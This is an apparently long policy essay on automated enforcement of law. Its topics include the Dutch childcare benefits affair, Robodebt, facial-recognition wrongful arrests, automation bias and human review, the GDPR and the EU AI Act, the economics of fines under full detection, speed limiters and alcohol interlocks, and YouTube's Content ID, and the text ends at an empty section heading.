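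A model trained on past applications helped choose whom to check by picking out suspicious applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data-protection authority later found this discriminatory. Officials also stopped payments to every parent at a suspected childcare organisation before investigating any of the parents. Senior staff discussed this as an "80/20" problem, assuming without data that 80 percent of the parents were in the wrong and 20 percent were not.

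A funding condition and court approval kept the policy going. The tax office got €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recover that amount every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. In 2009, the state's lawyer had advised that the office could reclaim part of an allowance and should judge each case on its merits, but also called the strict approach "arguable". The office chose the strict approach, and the highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019.

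This makes the affair weaker evidence against automation than Robodebt. People chose the harshest reading of the law and applied it, and judges upheld it. It is hard to say how much the risk model contributed, partly because the inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles. The affair is stronger evidence against the idea that human review will protect people from a bad flag. Officials who reviewed flagged files expected fraud and treated small errors as proof of it. When a parent objected, nobody independent of the first assessor looked at the case.

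DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though the figure doesn't show how many of them would have stayed at home without the debts.

Compensation has been slow and inaccurate. By the end of 2023, 68,376 people had come forward, and 33,335 had passed a light check that entitled them to €30,000 (DutchNews.nl, 2024). *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene* (NL Times, 2025) reported a committee's warning that full redress could take 15 to 20 years. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) reported that at least 20,000 recipients had not been victims. At €30,000 each, that is at least €600 million. Like averaging, the light check was quick because it avoided a close look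 at each case, but this time the mistakes favoured the citizen.

### Small error rates and large numbers

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Michigan's unemployment-benefit system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that when officials reviewed some of them, 93 percent of the findings were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate applies to cases the computer decided. The rate is the share of accusations that were false, so it does not measure how many honest claimants the system did not accuse.

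A far better system can still harm many people if it issues enough penalties. If 1 percent of penalties are wrong, an agency that issues 2,000 penalises 20 people by mistake, and one that issues 2 million penalises 20,000. If 5 percent of those 20,000 people appeal and all of them win, the agency corrects 1,000 errors and leaves 19,000 in place. If only one in 2,000 appealed, as with Robodebt, the agency would correct ten.

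Low appeal rates also make a system look better than it is. A thousand successful appeals among 2 million penalties is one in 2,000, which an agency could present as a sign of accuracy. New York's transport department makes a similar inference when it describes uncontested speed-camera tickets as accepted.

Some people with good cases are less likely to appeal than others. Appealing takes time, records and some confidence in dealing with officials, and Carney cites research that such burdens fall hardest on people with the fewest resources. Von Ungern-Sternberg counts the burden of legal disputes as a harm of automated enforcement, even for people who win.

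Human officials make mistakes too, and an error rate of 1 percent may be lower than theirs. Nobody could correct all the scattered misjudgments of a thousand patrol officers, but software repeats the same error. Once somebody finds the fault, the agency can correct every case it affected, as Australia did when it refunded hundreds of thousands of people.

But an agency can do this only if it knows which cases the fault affected. Australia's department had not labelled Robodebt cases in its files, so to count the cases that had reached the tribunal, staff had to search by hand for suspiciously even runs of fortnightly earnings.

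### When people review the machine's work

The usual remedy is to have a person check each decision. Angela Lipps's case shows how little this can achieve.

On 14 July 2025, officers arrested Lipps at her home in Tennessee for a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, where she says she had never been. Vagle (2026) recounts in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that she was in a Tennessee jail until October and then in a Fargo jail until Christmas Eve, when she left in her summer clothes.

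Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run photos from fake IDs through facial recognition software, which returned Lipps as a match. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also submitted the surveillance photos. The police chief later pointed out that the photo on a fake ID does not have to show the person using it. The software could therefore have matched the photo correctly and still led the police to the wrong woman.

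People handled this case at every stage. Detectives received the match, prosecutors brought the charges and officials in two states kept Lipps in jail. None of them seems to have checked where she was at the time of the fraud. Ordinary bank records would have cleared her. A&E Crime + Investigation reports that transactions placed her in Tennessee and that, by her own account, a five-minute conversation with a detective got her released. According to The Jerusalem Post, prosecutors dropped the charges "without prejudice", so they can file them again.

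The ACLU of Georgia lists more than a dozen wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches, so Fargo's mistake was not unique. Because the list includes only failures, it cannot show how often such matches mislead the police.

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated flight using reliable instruments, and some of them also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert them to events, they missed more of them than people without the aid did. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though the instruments contradicted it.

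More recent research suggests that the problem may not be specific to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the childcare affair had just made them wary. The Fargo case is quite consistent with these results, since its detectives trusted another police department at least as much as they trusted the software.

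Reviewers can only catch errors if they have enough time. If a Robodebt officer had needed ten minutes for each letter, the department would have needed about 90 full-time officers to review 20,000 letters a week. Those officers would also have needed information from outside the system, just as Fargo's detectives needed Lipps's bank records. A whistleblower at Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, said staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided.

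The same whistleblower described instructions that made it hard for staff to correct errors, so even an officer with time and information might have lacked the authority to act. Incentives also matter, since a Dutch official who cleared a parent made it harder for the tax office to recover its €25 million.

An agency should also record how often its reviewers overrule the machine. Steve Silva, the officer who reviewed red-light tickets in Modesto, rejected about 20 percent of them, which is good evidence that he was checking them. If a reviewer never rejects anything, the machine may be excellent, or the reviewer may just be clicking "approve". The agency can find out which by slipping in some cases it knows to be wrong.

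### What the law guarantees

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires the decision, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Where the decision is based on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A separate directive with a similar rule covers police work on criminal offences.

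Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency might escape it by having someone glance at each case. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, the Dutch officials' manual checks might not have taken the risk model outside Article 22. But a government can still pass a law authorising automated penalties, and people's protection then depends largely on how good the safeguards are.

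The EU's AI Act is more specific about what human oversight should involve. For "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing and those that decide whether to reclaim benefits, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must give them training and authority. For facial identification, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt the police. Such a rule might have helped Lipps, but only if the second person had asked which photo the software had matched.

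These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing. The duties may also not cover simple systems, because the Act is not meant to apply to software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt, which relied mostly on division and subtraction, would probably fall outside the Act, while the Dutch risk model would probably count as AI because it learned from examples.

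China's revised Administrative Penalty Law, in force since July 2021, regulates penalties based on evidence from automatic monitoring equipment such as traffic cameras. Agencies must check that the equipment meets legal and technical standards, put up clear signs and publish its locations. They must then review each record, and they cannot base a penalty on a record that has not been reviewed or that fails review. The agency must also tell people promptly what they are accused of and make it easy for them to look up the record and respond.

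On paper, this protects a driver better than Article 22, because it applies whether or not a decision was "solely" automated, and the penalty is invalid if the review never happened. But the law does not specify how carefully the reviewer must check the decision. It also covers only penalties, so it may not apply to a demand to repay a benefit, which governments usually treat as recovering a debt.

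### Technological due process

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automated systems undermine the two basic guarantees of American due process: notice of the government's reasons and a fair chance to answer them. A letter that gives only a result isn't proper notice, and a hearing isn't fair if the official who runs it presumes that the computer is right.

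Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that a notice can explain it. Hearing officers would learn about automation bias and have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. Agencies would test their software, let the public see and comment on its rules, and avoid automating decisions that call for discretion. An audit trail would have let the student in the example see that the department had divided a year's income by 26, an easy error to spot.

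One reply is that people need accurate decisions more than they need human ones. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq suggested a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead. This makes sense for a speed camera, whose accuracy an agency can measure. It would help someone in Lipps's position less, because even a very accurate facial recognition system would not have shown whether the woman in the photo was the one who used the ID.

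In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He doubts that reviewers can do what these policies expect, and warns that a nominal human check can make a flawed system look acceptable. He would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that people can actually oversee it. This would return the burden of proof to the government, which bore it before Robodebt.

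Carney similarly objects that rights of appeal cannot keep up with mass decisions when so few people appeal. Australia has since replaced its tribunal with one that can refer recurring problems to the departments responsible, which must report within three months on what they have done but do not have to fix the problems. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) went further, recommending that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, open the underlying rules to independent experts, and face audits by a body with power to monitor them.

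The Australian Government accepted the commission's 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but rejected a closing proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act that use computer programs to make significant decisions about people must say so in their privacy policies. According to Carney, they still do not have to disclose how the programs work. The student could find out that a computer had calculated the debt, but not that it had averaged the income.

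## Enforcing every violation under penalties set for partial enforcement

Even if an automated system fines only people who broke the law, the fines can be far too heavy. A legislature that expects the police to catch one violation in a hundred has reason to set a higher fine than one that expects them to catch every violation. If detection becomes nearly complete and the fine stays the same, people pay much more in total for the same conduct.

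### Why catching everyone was rarely worth the cost

In *Crime and Punishment*, an economic essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished. The question arises because enforcement costs money, and at some point preventing one more offence costs more than the offence itself would. In 1965, American governments spent an average of about $500 on police and courts for each reported major felony.

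Stigler (1974 [1970]) observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a state with enough police officers could identify almost every speeding car. States do not try, because it would be too expensive. They can rely instead on the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. In Stigler's example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction has an expected cost of $100. Doubling the fine costs the state almost nothing, while doubling the chance of conviction means hiring people. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them severely.

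Stigler also argued against punishing minor offences too severely. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000. Penalties therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the offence, so that people who have decided to break the law still have a reason to commit a lesser offence rather than a worse one. Economists call this marginal deterrence.

### The same fine at full detection

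Suppose a commuter speeds twice every working day, or about 500 times a year. The fine is $200, and the police catch 1 percent of violations. Each violation has an expected cost of $2, so the commuter pays about $1,000 a year for about five tickets. If a machine detects every violation and the fine stays the same, the commuter owes about $100,000 a year.

Hardly anyone would keep speeding long enough to owe that much, but the first tickets take time to arrive. Virginia gives a city ten business days to issue a red-light summons. If the first speeding notice took that long, the commuter would already owe $4,000.

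In the basic economic model, a driver speeds if the benefit is greater than the expected penalty, *p* × *f*, where *p* is the probability of detection and *f* is the fine. If the probability rises from *p₀* to *p₁*, deterrence stays constant when the fine changes from *f₀* to *f₀* × *p₀* / *p₁*.

| Share of violations detected | Fine that keeps the expected penalty at $2 |
|---|---|
| 1% | $200 |
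| 10% | $20 |
| 50% | $4 |
| 100% | $2 |

This assumes that drivers care only about the average cost. Becker cited early studies of American felonies in which offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment. If drivers respond the same way, a $2 fine that is certain deters them more than a 1 percent chance of a $200 fine, and the fine could fall even further.

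Keeping deterrence constant may be the wrong aim, however, since the old level depended partly on what the police could afford. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) derives the best fine from the harm a violation does. The expected penalty, *p* × *f*, should equal that harm, *h*, so that people break the rule only when they gain more than others lose. The fine should therefore be *h* / *p*. Suppose each of the commuter's violations does an average of $10 of harm to other people. With 1 percent detection, the fine would have to be $1,000, which many people could not pay. With certain detection, it would be $10. A $2 fine would then be too low, while a $200 fine would deter even a driver who stood to gain $50 from a violation that did $10 of harm.

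Polinsky and Shavell add that when detection is expensive, the best expected penalty is somewhat lower than the harm, because enforcing a little less saves money and the extra violations come from people who gain nearly as much as the harm they cause. This reason disappears once detection costs nothing. For people who dislike risk, the best policy would then be to detect every violation and set the fine equal to the harm. The theory therefore doesn't support keeping enforcement incomplete for its own sake, but it is a strong argument against combining complete detection with the old fines.

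The theory fits some laws much better than others. It treats the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which makes sense when a speeding driver saves ten minutes. Stigler doubted that it made sense for murder, rape or arson. If the aim is to prevent every murder, better detection is no reason to reduce the sentence. Outdated penalties are therefore mostly a problem for common, fairly minor violations.

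Enforcement that costs an agency little can also burden everyone else. Stigler complained that agencies ignore the costs they impose on the people they regulate, and argued that the state should in principle reimburse acquitted defendants. Even with a $2 fine, the commuter would receive 500 notices a year, and spending five minutes checking each one would take about 42 hours.

### Punishment beyond what legislators expected

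Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, applies similar reasoning to American federal law. He argues that Congress set harsh penalties knowing that prosecutors would concentrate on serious cases and mostly ignore minor ones. If AI systems enforce the law against everyone who breaks it, total punishment rises above what Congress intended, even though no sentence exceeds the legal maximum. Rozenshtein imagines a president ordering the immigration authorities to build a system that finds every visa overstay and automatically starts a case against each person.

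Existing law might not prevent this. The Supreme Court has generally let agencies decide which violations to ignore, on the grounds that they have to allocate scarce resources. Rozenshtein points out that without scarcity, leniency becomes a choice that officials have to justify. A president could then argue that the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully requires full enforcement. Kolt also expects that AI agents could make it possible to penalise the most minor infractions.

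Rozenshtein does not show what Congress expected when it passed any particular statute. Some legislators may have chosen a penalty because they thought every violator deserved it, in which case full enforcement would carry out their wishes. But a weaker version of the argument still holds, because neither legislators nor voters had seen what the law would do if officials applied it to everyone.

Speed limits offer better evidence that lawmakers and officials expected violations. *Ideal Enforcement* (Smith, Michael and Ehsani, 2024) uses traffic law to examine what should happen as near-complete enforcement becomes technically possible. It reports that authorities set many American speed limits so that 15 percent of drivers will exceed them, a practice it says has been deservedly criticized. If such a road carried 10,000 cars a day, fining every speeder $200 would produce about 1,500 tickets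 and $300,000 in fines on the first day, which the officials who set the limit are very unlikely to have wanted.

### Laws that expose almost everyone

Some laws are so broad that ordinary people break them without noticing. One local ordinance in the United States reserves bike paths for bicycles and pedestrians, so a child who rides a scooter on one breaks the law. This causes little trouble as long as an official with common sense decides whom to cite.

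Local laws like this one were hard to study until recently because they were scattered across thousands of websites. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) collected the codes of 9,239 American cities and counties, about 7 million pages. Among other things, it measures "enforcement discretion", the degree to which a person's exposure to enforcement depends on an official's choice instead of the person's own conduct. An ordinance scores high if it both exposes many people, because its conditions are vague or very common, and leaves officials free to decide whether, when and against whom to act.

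To produce the scores, the researchers had a language model compare pairs of ordinances and pick the one that allowed more discretion. The model judged each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever text came first. A rating system designed for ranking players then turned 200,000 of these comparisons into scores for 10,000 ordinances. The researchers trained a smaller model to predict the scores from the text and used it to score more than 2 million passages. For the four qualities they measured this way, the smaller model's predictions correlated with the original scores at 0.82 to 0.94.

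These correlations show that the small model imitates the large one well, but lawyers might disagree with both. The scores also measure only the wording of the ordinances, not how many residents break them or how often officials enforce them, so LOCUS cannot establish that nearly everyone is a violator. It is more useful for finding ordinances that somebody should reread before automating their enforcement.

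Automation would affect the two parts of the score differently. If a machine cited every violator, officials could no longer choose whom to cite, but just as many people would be exposed. The bike-path ordinance would become less discretionary and much more punitive. Only a change in its wording would help the child on the scooter.

The people most exposed may be those who can least afford to comply. *Ideal enforcement* gives the example of people who take unlicensed shuttles from illegal apartments to unlawful jobs. Such a person breaks several laws before work. Sensors in vehicles may eventually be able to detect many such violations.

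### Mercy, luck and bias

Defenders of discretion point to cases in which breaking a rule is reasonable. Hartzog and colleagues mention a person under a restraining order whose only way home is over a bridge inside the forbidden area. *Ideal enforcement* describes a driver who crosses a double yellow line to avoid a fallen cyclist, which is clearly the safe choice. Crossing it to give a cyclist more room is probably safe too, while speeding up to pass a tractor is harder to judge. Courts can excuse some of these violations as necessary to prevent a greater harm, but an officer can let all of them go without a court case.

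But most of the leniency in the present system comes from luck rather than mercy. About 495 of the commuter's 500 violations go unpunished, mainly because no officer was there. This luck helps a reckless driver as much as one rushing to hospital. Removing it would do little harm to justice if fines were set at the right level for full enforcement.

Officers don't choose evenly when they decide whom to stop. The Chicago research compared groups of drivers on the same roads. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) tests this more directly, using phone data to measure how fast 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft were driving in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a speeding citation. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color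 more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) reports that the researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, suggests that speed cameras could reduce such selective enforcement, but cautions that the results may not hold for other drivers or other states.

The officers' choices set a different expected penalty for each group. If a white commuter with 500 violations a year pays $1,000 in fines, a minority commuter who drives identically pays between $1,240 and $1,330. Full detection would remove this gap, but with a $200 fine both would owe $100,000, leaving the minority commuter much worse off than before. If the fine were also cut to $2, both would pay $1,000.

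Hartzog and colleagues accept that police discretion has serious problems. They cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who argues that replacing traffic stops with cameras could change policing dramatically, because the stops are so often pretexts. Cameras would also address Sparks and Jayaram's complaint that drivers depend on an officer's will.

A city could automate detection and still keep some of this discretion by letting human reviewers forgive violations afterwards, for stated reasons. Since the system would record every violation, outsiders could check whom the reviewers forgave, which nobody can do when a patrol officer lets a driver go. Reviewers could still be biased, and drivers who know how to ask for leniency would probably get more of it.

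### Changing the law instead

One objection is that legislatures should repeal bad laws and reduce excessive fines instead of relying on the police to miss most violations. When a bad law is weakly enforced, the voters who would want to change it can fail to notice it. Full enforcement would make them notice, though many people might face heavy penalties before the legislature acted.

Legislatures do seem to adjust penalties sometimes when enforcement is automated. Virginia and New York both limit traffic camera penalties to $50. Voters and local politicians have gone further in some places. Hartzog and colleagues report that 59 percent of voters in Arlington, Texas, supported banning red-light cameras in 2015. The ban protected drivers from the fines but gave up whatever safety benefit the cameras had.

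Penalties are adjusted less reliably when an agency can automate under powers it already has. When Robodebt multiplied the number of reviews, Australia's benefits department kept its power to add a 10 percent penalty. In the Netherlands, the all-or-nothing treatment of childcare benefits lasted until the highest administrative court changed its position in 2019. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a similar problem in American agencies, which increasingly avoid updating their rules because the procedure is slow and legally risky. Revenue can also discourage adjustment. Philadelphia collected $17 million from red-light cameras in 2013, and a city with that much income from fines has a reason not to lower them.

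These few cases fit a simple explanation, though they don't prove a general rule. Legislators who have to authorise a camera must think about the penalty for the violations it detects when detection improves, but nothing forces them to do so when an agency merely buys better software. A legislature could fix this by requiring a new vote on the penalty before any agency automates enforcement of an existing law.

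### Cheaper tickets, warnings and caps

If legislators did take such a vote, they could soften full enforcement in several ways. The table compares the commuter with an occasional speeder who breaks the limit ten times a year, assuming neither changes how they drive.

| Policy | Commuter (500 violations) | Occasional speeder (10 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| $200 fine, 1% detected (average) | $1,000 | $20 |
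| $200 fine, all detected | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Same, with a tolerance that excuses nine in ten | $10,000 | $200 |
| Same, with a yearly cap of $1,000 and no tolerance | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $2 fine, all detected | $1,000 | $20 |
| $2 fine, all detected, first ten violations bring only a warning | $980 | $0 |

The cap works badly because the commuter reaches it on the third working day of the year and can then speed for free for the rest of the year. Stigler described the same problem with the thief. The occasional speeder also ends up paying as much as the commuter.

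A tolerance excuses small lapses but does nothing about the size of the fine for everyone else.

If the system sends only warnings for the first few weeks, fines don't build up before the first notice arrives, and the commuter finds out about the system before owing $4,000.

Lowering the fine addresses the problem most directly, but it has drawbacks too. Mailing a $2 ticket might cost more than $2, so a city would probably have to send a monthly bill. Drivers who can easily afford the bill may treat it as a toll. This is acceptable in Polinsky and Shavell's model as long as the fine covers the harm, but many people expect a speed limit to apply to everyone regardless of income. A $50 fine fails to deter New York's most persistent speeders, and a $2 fine would probably deter even fewer people.

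A graduated fine avoids some of these problems. A driver might pay $2 for going slightly over the limit and $200 for going 30 mph over it, while repeat offenders might pay more or have their licences suspended. Dangerous drivers would still have a strong reason to slow down.

Smith and colleagues offer a broader framework. They distinguish perfect enforcement from ideal enforcement, which is whatever level is best for society. *Ideal enforcement* ends with five principles:

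- Define the goals broadly.
- Count costs and benefits, including abstract or uncertain ones.
- Concentrate on the decisions of regulators and designers.
- Make good behaviour easy and bad behaviour hard.
- Reassess as norms, values and technology change.

The third principle is the most distinctive because it directs attention to the people who designed the road when 1,500 drivers a day exceed the limit on a wide road. The other principles are sensible but don't settle the hard choices. Two cities could both count the psychological burden of surveillance against the same camera, but give it very different weights and reach opposite conclusions.

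### Keeping some inefficiency

Hartzog and colleagues propose that when an agency automates one stage of enforcement, it should generally preserve a proportional amount of inefficiency and human judgment at another. They suggest three sources of inefficiency: human review, countermeasures to avoid detection, and "governors", meaning legal or technical limits on what a system may do.

Richmond has automated the detection of red-light violations that almost always went unpunished before. Under the proposal, the city should compensate with inefficiency at the analysis or action stage. Officers do review the images, but if they rejected 20 percent of cases, as Steve Silva did in Modesto, the other 80 percent would still lead to tickets. To restore the old odds of being ticketed, officers would have to reject nearly every valid case, which would leave little reason to have the cameras.

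Hartzog and colleagues approvingly quote an Iowa City ordinance that forbids using cameras, plate readers or drones for traffic tickets unless an officer or parking attendant is present, sees the violation and personally issues the ticket. This preserves nearly all the inefficiency of manual enforcement and gives up most of the benefit of using cameras.

Richmond can't use the proposal to decide whether to follow Modesto or Iowa City, because the proposal doesn't define how to measure "proportional." The word could refer to hours of work, the cost of each ticket or the share of violations that go unpunished, and each would lead to a different policy. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that their theory needs to be refined for specific circumstances.

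Who bears the inefficiency also matters. Hartzog and colleagues suggest human-run appeals as one place to preserve it. Robodebt's appeals were also run by humans, and were slow and laborious mainly for the people the department had wrongly accused. Making the agency do extra work before it issues a penalty protects people much better than making them do extra work to appeal it.

Countermeasures to automated enforcement have a similar problem. A mask that defeats facial recognition can protect a peaceful protester, and Hartzog and colleagues reasonably want the law to allow some countermeasures of this kind. But in New York, drivers with fake or covered number plates escape speeding tickets while honest drivers pay.

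Governors, or built-in limits on enforcement, are easier to defend. Virginia's cap on camera intersections and its half-second grace period are public and apply to everyone, and no driver has to persuade an officer to respect them. But a legislature that sets such limits is deciding how much enforcement it wants, and it does not need a theory of inefficiency to do that.

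## Making violations impossible by design

Lower fines and tolerances still leave drivers free to break the limit and pay. A car that cannot exceed the limit takes that choice away. Because there is no violation to photograph, no driver is summoned and no court hears a case. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) distinguishes telling people that they "shouldn't" commit a crime, as ordinary enforcement does, from using a device like this to ensure that they "can't".

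Prevention has benefits besides avoiding crashes. Police have no reason to stop the driver, and no family loses a parent to prison. Rich also points out that a device in every car affects all drivers equally, whereas police and prosecutors have to choose whom to pursue.

But without a court case, people also lose the chance to contest a mistake before it affects them. A driver who gets a mistaken ticket in Richmond receives a summons and can demand a hearing before paying, whereas a sober driver whose car wrongly refuses to start has already missed work by the time anyone examines the device. Rich adds that people may not know the government has closed off an option, in which case they will not know to complain.

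A failed attempt to commit a crime normally shows a guilty mind, but a record of attempts blocked by a preventive device is weak evidence against anybody. A careful person who is unsure whether two glasses of wine are too many may try the ignition just to find out, trusting the device to stop them if necessary. Rich notes that an observer cannot tell this person from someone who wants to drive drunk.

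### Four degrees of prevention

Devices differ in how far a person can override them. For a speed limiter, the main degrees are:

| Degree | What happens at the limit | What the driver can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A light or sound comes on | Ignore it |
| Resistance | The pedal pushes back or the car slows gently | Press harder |
| Logged override | The car holds the limit until the driver presses a button, and records the press | Speed, and explain later |
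| Hard block | The car holds the limit | Nothing |

In 2005, the British researchers Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated that a system that only told drivers the speed limit would prevent 18 percent of fatal crashes, while one that held cars to the limit and that drivers could not override would prevent 37 percent. They predicted these figures from the relationship between speed and crashes. The estimates suggest that about half the benefit of the mandatory system comes from taking away the driver's choice.

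Logging overrides brings back much of ordinary enforcement, because there is again a violation, a record of it and perhaps a hearing. It also creates data. Rich warns that a speed limiter could easily include an unnecessary tracking device, and that governments and companies would push for one.

### Speed limiters and alcohol interlocks

Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which works out the local limit from road signs, digital maps or both. Manufacturers can choose whether it responds to speeding with a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or an automatic reduction in speed. But the regulation requires that drivers be able to exceed the limit, so the system discourages speeding without making it impossible. Drivers can also switch it off, though it comes back on the next time they start the car.

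EU law is stricter with trucks. Since the 1990s, it has required limiters that hold heavy trucks to 90 km/h, with no override button. This is a hard block on the motorway, but the same truck can still drive at 90 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

American states have mostly targeted drivers with a record. Since July 2026, Virginia courts have been able to order limiters for people convicted of certain serious speeding offences. From 2029, Washington State will require limiters for some drivers who lose their licences over speeding and want to drive again, but these drivers will be able to override the limiter three times a month. California's legislature voted in 2024 to require only a warning in all new cars, but the governor vetoed the bill.

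Alcohol interlocks are also mostly for people with a conviction. The driver blows into a tube, and the engine will not start if the breath contains too much alcohol. Because a sober friend could blow instead, the device requires further samples during the trip. Failing one of these does not stop the engine, since that would be dangerous in traffic, but the device records the failure and may sound the horn.

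Few of these devices meet Rich's definition of an impossibility structure. Such a structure must be a government measure, make a crime practically impossible rather than merely unwise, and apply to everyone, not only to people a court has found likely to offend. EU speed assistance fails the second condition. Virginia's limiters and court-ordered interlocks fail the third, because a judge has already reviewed the driver's conduct. The truck limiter comes closest to meeting the definition, and nobody seems to have shown that three decades of use have damaged truck drivers' moral judgment.

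An alcohol detector in every car would also meet the definition. In 2021, the US Congress told the road-safety regulator to require new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The regulator missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule. Rich recalls that in the 1970s the same regulator briefly required cars that would not start until the driver buckled up. After an outcry about "Big Brotherism", Congress barred the regulator from requiring such cars.

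Even a very accurate detector would stop many sober people from driving. If drivers start their cars 500 million times a day and the detector wrongly blocks one sober start in 100,000, it strands about 5,000 people daily. Rich explains that designers can reduce this number by raising the threshold, but then more drunk drivers can start their cars. Designers also have to decide whether a car will start when its detector is broken.

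### Two and a half billion copyright claims

YouTube's copyright filter, Content ID, works on a much larger scale. Rightsholders, such as record labels and film studios, supply reference copies of their works, and software compares uploads with them. When it finds a match, it automatically does what the rightsholder has chosen: block the video, collect its advertising revenue or just track its views. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest figures:

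| Content ID in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Rightsholders using the system | 4,454 |
| Claims disputed by uploaders | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes resolved in the uploader's favour | 67.42% |
| Appeals won by uploaders whose dispute failed | 75% |
| Claims that went so far that the rightsholder had to sue or give up | 10,698 |
| Share of those that led to a lawsuit | Under 1% |

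In over 90 percent of Content ID claims, rightsholders chose to collect the revenue, which leaves the video online. So at most 250 million claims could have blocked anything.

Some of YouTube's rules are stricter. According to its *Learn about copyright claims*, YouTube blocks short vertical videos that run for more than a minute and have an active copyright claim, even if the rightsholder would have allowed them. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) describes a newer kind of claim, over AI imitations of a person, that blocks a video with no option to share its revenue instead.

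The low dispute rate is consistent with an accurate filter, since most people who upload a hit song know they don't own it. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested the filter with several thousand private uploads and call its technology advanced, in contrast to the institutional arrangements around it.

But people also have reasons not to dispute a bad claim. They may not care who gets the few cents a holiday video earns, or they may live off their videos and fear for their account, because a dispute can end in a formal takedown and a strike against the channel. Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes a report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which found that creators give up revenue and "endlessly edit and re-edit lawful expression" to satisfy the filter. The dispute figures leave out lawful clips that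 creators cut before uploading.

The success rate also doesn't mean that two-thirds of all claims are wrong, because people are more likely to dispute a claim when they have a good case. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a dispute counts as a win for the uploader even if the rightsholder lets 30 days pass without responding.

Disputes removed about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 percent of the total. Nobody checked the other 2.49 billion in this way. If 5 percent of those were invalid, there would be about 125 million more bad claims, 14 times as many as the disputes removed. YouTube's figures don't show whether the filter made that many additional mistakes or almost none.

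Human claimants may not do better than automated systems. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, uploaders disputed 1.13 percent of manual claims and 0.54 percent of automated ones, but people may have handled the harder cases.

Better matching would not solve the problem Samantha Shokin faced, because software can establish that two recordings are the same but not who owns them. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) reports that she recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic. The song is in the public domain, but a company called Media Nov Records claimed her recording and got it removed, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026). The company used a takedown request, not a Content ID match. Novaknown's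 *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) adds that YouTube put a strike on her channel and rejected both her appeals, and that the company dropped its claim within minutes of an email from a reporter.

Content ID does not meet Rich's definition either, because a private company runs it. If the American government required such a filter, the requirement would raise a constitutional problem. Rich points out that a mandatory block stops speech before anyone hears it, which the First Amendment strongly disfavours. EFF also argues that a legal mandate would entrench YouTube, since no competitor could afford a comparable system.

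### The argument from moral choice

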